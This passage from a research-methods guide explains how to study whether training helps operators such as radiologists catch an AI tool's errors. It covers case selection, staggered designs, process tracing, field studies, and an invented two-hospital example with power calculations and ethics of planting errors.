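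Many researchers would look for two organisations whose only relevant difference is their training, but real pairs always differ in other ways. The Patriot and AEGIS crews that Kahn and colleagues compared, for example, also differed in their missions and staffing. With data on a large number of hospitals, researchers can improve the match by estimating how likely each hospital was to adopt a training course, given its size, caseload and staffing. They then pair each hospital that adopted the course with one that was equally likely to adopt it but didn't. This method accounts only for the characteristics in the data, which probably won't include how much the managers care about errors.

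The opposite approach is to choose organisations that differ in almost everything except their training and results. If a large city hospital and a small chemical plant both train with staged failures and both catch most errors, then good results evidently don't require a large staff or a medical education. Seawright and Gerring say this design can show that such conditions are unnecessary but gives only weak evidence of the cause. The hospital and the plant might both have unusually good managers, for example.

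Studying one organisation before and after a change in training keeps many of its characteristics constant, but other things may change at the same time, as in the Polish colonoscopy study. The comparison can also mislead if managers ordered the training after an unusually bad year. Such a year is often partly bad luck, so the next one will tend to be better even if the training has no effect.

Staggering the training across sites helps separate its effects from those of other changes. Every site gets the training, but on a different date, so researchers can use the sites still waiting to estimate what would have happened without it. For example, if three hospitals hold the course in April, July and October, and each improves after its own course, a software update that reached all of them in April can't explain the pattern. Researchers should randomize the order, because otherwise the most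 enthusiastic hospital will probably go first.

### Why accidents alone mislead

If every case in a study ended in an accident, the researcher can't tell whether operators who avoided one were better trained. Accidents still attract researchers because investigators have already collected the documents. Studying only hospitals with excellent safety records would cause the same problem in reverse. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, demonstrated the problem by testing the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases selected without regard to the outcome, and each time reached different conclusions from the original study. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, argue that qualitative researchers need to worry about this selection bias even if they don't care whether their findings apply more widely.

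Accident reports are still a good source of ideas to test, provided the researcher considers who wrote them. According to *Machine Failing*, the members of military boards of inquiry are typically operators who want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times and to the operators' experience nearly 20 times, but never to the contractor, RCA. A case study based on that report alone would therefore leave out the developer.

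Evidence from before the accident is valuable because hindsight can't have influenced it. Government auditors finished the interviews for their report on weaknesses in AEGIS testing about three months before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, although they published the report three weeks afterward. A researcher studying a hospital should look for training plans, complaints and emails from before anything went wrong.

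### From the course to the outcome

The researcher then has to document each step: the training given, the knowledge gained, the operators' behaviour at work and the effect on safety. For the first step, the researcher uses attendance lists and the course material to establish what training took place. Donald Kirkpatrick's four levels, a widely used scheme for evaluating training, cover the later steps.

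| Level | Question | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did operators find the course useful? | Questionnaire | They may feel better prepared without deciding any better |
| Learning | Can they do what it taught? | Test before and after the course | They may forget it within months |
| Behaviour | Do they check the system differently at work? | Logs and observation | They may open the right evidence and not take it in |
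| Results | Do fewer wrong decisions get through? | Planted errors and later outcomes | Colleagues may be correcting their mistakes |

Reaction is the easiest level to measure and the least informative, as the recruitment experiment showed.

Measuring only the final level is risky too. In *Operating in the shadows*, Beane studied surgical teams that usually had well-maintained robots but sometimes had to use an unreliable one. Patients did just as well with the unreliable robot because the staff did extra work, much of it unnoticed, to make up for its faults. A hospital that looked only at patient outcomes would have concluded that the robot's condition made no difference.

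Documenting every step also shows what to fix if trained radiologists catch no more errors than before. If they did poorly on the test at the end of the course, the course may have taught them badly. If they passed but the logs show no change in how they check the tool, they may have too little time to check it more carefully. If they check more and still miss the errors, they may need practice at interpreting what they see.

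### Process tracing

Process tracing tests an explanation within a single case. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the researcher's questions and hypotheses. The researcher works out what else should be true if the explanation is right, then looks for it.

If a hospital's radiologists begin to catch more of an AI tool's errors, a researcher might hypothesize that a course caused this by teaching them to compare the tool's marks with the patient's earlier scan. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing does not prove it. In this case, the improvement must have come after the course. If the radiologists were already catching as many errors in the month before the course, the researcher should abandon the hypothesis.

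By contrast, passing a "smoking-gun" test nearly proves the hypothesis, but failing it barely weakens it. For example, the viewing logs might show that each radiologist started opening earlier scans in the week of their own course, and that the additional errors they caught were ones that only an earlier scan would expose. That would be hard to explain any other way. If the logs don't show this pattern, the course might still have helped in some other way.

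Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, notes that these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, the mathematics of updating a belief in response to evidence. Let p be the researcher's initial confidence in the hypothesis, a the probability of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and b the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. After finding the evidence, the researcher's confidence should be:

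pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

The table uses invented values of a and b and starts from 50% confidence.

| Test | a | b | Confidence after passing | Confidence after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the improvement came after the course | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun: the logs match each person's course date | 0.40 | 0.02 | 95% | 38% |

Researchers seldom agree on exact values, but writing down rough ones before opening the logs makes it harder to exaggerate the evidence later. Collier also warns against applying the categories rigidly, since the same evidence can serve as a different test depending on what the researcher already knows. According to BetterEvaluation, evaluators rarely have evidence that both confirms one explanation and rules out all the others.

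In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits Zaks with showing that rival explanations can both be right. The hospital may have recruited more careful radiologists in the same year, and both the course and the recruitment may have helped. Strong evidence that the course worked would not rule out an effect from the recruitment.

### Three field studies to learn from

In *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986), Barley compared two Massachusetts radiology departments that introduced identical CT scanners. He observed the doctors and the technologists, who operate the machines, before the scanners arrived and for almost nine months afterwards. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) describes what happened in the two departments.

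At the hospital that Barley called Suburban, an experienced radiologist worked more and more closely with the technologists, two of whom already knew CT. In the fourth week, five radiologists who were new to CT began taking turns in the unit, and the technologists found themselves discreetly teaching them. These radiologists, who weren't used to seeming ignorant, became hostile and retreated to their office, so the technologists made the routine decisions alone.

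At Urban, two radiologists who knew about CT directed eight technologists who had transferred from other kinds of imaging. The radiologists gave orders without explaining them, so the technologists kept asking what to do. The radiologists took these questions as a sign that the technologists weren't trying to learn, and controlled them more closely.

Barley supported these descriptions by measuring the share of operating decisions that doctors made over time, which is a good example for a study of training to follow. Black and colleagues built a mathematical model from the published material and concluded that a new technology's benefits are likely to arrive fastest when expertise is balanced between the two groups. In *Same technology, different outcome?*, Hunter (2010) also reanalysed the original study. Researchers studying training should therefore record what everyone around the operator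 knows, including people who did not take the course, and publish enough detail for others to test a different explanation.

Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) shows why a case study needs more than official training records. In *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), Beane describes observing 94 operations at five hospitals, for a total of 478 hours. The approved way to learn surgery was to take a gradually larger part in real operations. This worked well for traditional surgery but badly for robotic surgery, which left trainees much less to do. Only a minority became competent, and they did so by specialising early, rehearsing with simulators and videos (one had watched the same hour-long video perhaps 200 times), or operating with little supervision, often in violation of hospital policy.

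Beane then interviewed people at 13 more hospitals, including trainees whom senior surgeons had rated as high-performing or average. The interviews were blinded, presumably so the ratings would not influence them. The average trainees were important because interviews with high performers alone could not have shown which habits set them apart. An employer's records would have shown that both groups had been through an approved programme.

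Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of one American hospital. They observed for more than 500 hours over ten months, documented over 1,000 cases and carried out 33 interviews. Because the departments belonged to the same hospital, hospital-wide policies were less likely to explain differences between them. The three AI tools were also similar, since all used neural networks, reported high performance and gave no reasons for their results. The tools did not change during the study, because American regulators do not allow approved clinical systems to keep learning.

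Radiologists in all three departments formed their own judgement before clicking to display the AI's result, but only the lung cancer radiologists regularly took that result into account. The other two departments mostly ignored it. A usage log would not have shown this difference. Lebovitz and colleagues traced it to the lung cancer radiologists' practice of working out how the AI's result related to their own findings. Senior and junior radiologists used the tools similarly, so length of experience doesn't seem to explain the difference.

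People may also pick up such habits without formal training. Galsgaard and Buch, who studied radiology staff at two Danish hospitals, describe a new kind of expertise that people develop by learning when to trust, question or override AI. Interviews and observation are the best way to find this expertise, but they can't show how many of the AI's errors people catch. To measure that, a researcher needs cases with known answers.

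### An example with two hospitals

In this invented example, hospitals A and B use the same AI tool to mark possible cancers on chest scans. Both give new users a two-hour introduction. Hospital A also runs a half-day session in which the tool's output includes planted errors, which an instructor then reveals. The researchers want to know whether radiologists at A catch more errors six months later, and if so, why.

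They would need these records:

- course material, attendance lists and test scores, including the names of people who missed the session
- the tool's software versions and settings at each hospital
- logs of the tool's output, each radiologist's first and final reading, and the images they opened
- rosters, caseloads and patients' later diagnoses

Researchers should interview radiologists who took the course, missed it or joined afterwards, and ask each to talk through a recent case in which they disagreed with the tool. Instructors can explain what they meant to teach. Managers should say why they bought the course or decided against it, because the reason may itself affect the error rate.

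The researchers should watch at least one training session at each hospital and a range of ordinary shifts, including busy ones and nights. Lebovitz and colleagues also observed radiologists working without AI, for instance when the tools were out of service, which helped them understand how the radiologists reasoned on their own.

To measure how many errors the radiologists catch, the researchers could add archived scans with confirmed diagnoses to each radiologist's worklist, 200 in all over a month. For ten of these, they would make the tool's output wrong by removing a correct mark or adding a false one. The planted errors should include some kinds that the course did not cover, since the Berlin students who had practised with missed alarms were no better at catching a false diagnosis.

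### How many planted errors?

Suppose the true catch rates are 60% at hospital A and 40% at hospital B. The researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the rates really differ by this much. The number of planted errors needed at each hospital is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, n is about 94.

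This assumes that every planted error is an independent test, as if 94 radiologists each saw one. In practice, a careful radiologist will catch most of their ten errors and a careless one will miss most of them, so ten results from one person provide less information than ten results from ten people. If each person sees m errors and the results within a person have a correlation of ρ, the researchers should multiply n by:

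1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each radiologist sees ten planted errors and the correlation is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each hospital needs about 179 planted errors, or 18 radiologists. Showing each radiologist 20 errors would reduce the number needed to 14, but a hospital with fewer than ten radiologists could not reach 80% power however many errors each one saw. These figures are for all errors combined. To compare the hospitals separately on cancers the tool missed and on its false marks, the researchers would need about 179 of each kind at each hospital.

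Researchers should also check whether the trained radiologists reject more of the tool's correct results. Distinguishing a wrong override rate of 1% from one of 5% takes about 282 independent correct results at each hospital. Eighteen radiologists who each see 190 correct results provide 3,420. But some people override much more readily than others, so these results are not independent, and 3,420 is enough only if the correlation within each person's results is below about 0.06.

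### Why the result would not isolate training

If hospital A's radiologists catch 60% of the planted errors and hospital B's catch 40%, the difference is unlikely to be luck. But hospital A might pay more and attract better radiologists, or give them more time for each scan. Its managers may have bought the training course because they already took errors seriously, and might have had good results without it.

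Planting more errors would not solve this problem. If catch rates at hospitals with identical training had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between two such hospitals would have a standard deviation of about 14 points. Roughly one pair in six would then differ by 20 points or more, even if the researchers measured both hospitals perfectly. Researchers can't estimate how much hospitals normally vary from a single pair, so they can't tell whether a 20-point difference is unusual.

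Researchers can measure this variation by studying more hospitals. If it is 10 points and each hospital contributes 179 planted errors, they would need about six hospitals with the course and six without it for 80% power. They should assign the course at random if they can. If hospitals choose for themselves, any difference could be due to management, since better-managed hospitals may buy more training.

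A cheaper improvement is to test hospitals A and B before the course as well. If A's catch rate rose from 45% to 60% and B's rose from 38% to 40%, the estimated effect of the course would be 13 points (15 minus 2) instead of 20. This removes the effect of constant differences between the hospitals, such as better pay at A, but not the effect of something else that changed only at A. Each round of testing also needs roughly twice as many planted errors as testing only after the course would, or somewhat fewer if the same radiologists take both tests.

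With a third hospital, the researchers could stagger the course. In the table, bold marks the quarters after each hospital's staff had taken it.

| Errors caught | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 41% | **60%** | **61%** | **59%** |
| Hospital B | 39% | 42% | **60%** | **62%** |
| Hospital C | 43% | 42% | 44% | **61%** |

Each invented rise comes after that hospital's own course, which would be strong evidence that the training caused it if the order was random. Three hospitals can take the course in six different orders, so rises unrelated to the course would still match the order by luck one time in six. With four hospitals this falls to one in 24, and with five to one in 120. The researchers should also check whether any radiologists work at more than one of the hospitals, because they could pass on what they learned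 to hospitals that haven't taken the course yet.

### Access and confidentiality

Organisations that are proud of their training are probably more willing to admit researchers, so the cases available may be better than average. Seawright and Gerring accept access as a practical reason for choosing a case, but say researchers must then work out how the case compares with the rest of the population. Before starting, researchers should get written agreement that they may publish unfavourable results and speak to staff who missed the training. Otherwise, managers may choose the interviewees.

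Barley gave the hospitals he studied invented names, as did Lebovitz and colleagues, who also identified radiologists only by a letter. This hides people's identities from outsiders but not necessarily from colleagues, who may recognise one of 18 radiologists from a quotation or a description of a case. Researchers may therefore have to change minor details or leave out a good quotation. Managers should see results only for the group, because radiologists who think a poor score could affect their job may refuse to take part or reject everything that looks like a test.

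Researchers may also see people break rules, as Beane did with surgical trainees who operated almost unsupervised. Researchers should decide beforehand what they will keep confidential and when danger to a patient would oblige them to speak up. Staff need to know this before they agree to be observed.

### The ethics of planting errors

Altering the AI's output for a current patient could lead to a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy. Using archived scans avoids this risk, provided the software keeps the test readings out of medical records. But with 18 radiologists reading 200 scans each, the test adds 3,600 readings at each hospital, which could delay reports for real patients unless the hospital pays for extra hours.

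Radiologists should give consent, but they can't know which scans are tests. The researchers could tell them that test scans will appear over the next few months, that the tool's output may be wrong, and that nobody will use the results to discipline them. This will probably make the radiologists more alert than usual, so both hospitals' catch rates may be too high. The comparison between the hospitals should still be reasonably fair.

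In training, instructors should reveal a planted error promptly so that people learn from it. In this test, however, immediate feedback would train hospital B's radiologists too, which would shrink the difference the researchers want to measure. Since no patient depends on the archived readings, the researchers can reasonably wait until the end of the month to show each radiologist which errors they caught and which they missed.

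The results may also reveal a danger to current patients. If hospital B's radiologists miss most of the cancers that the tool overlooks, the researchers should warn the hospital immediately rather than wait until they publish, even if it then brings in the training early and ends the comparison. They should agree with both hospitals in advance how low a catch rate would require this warning.
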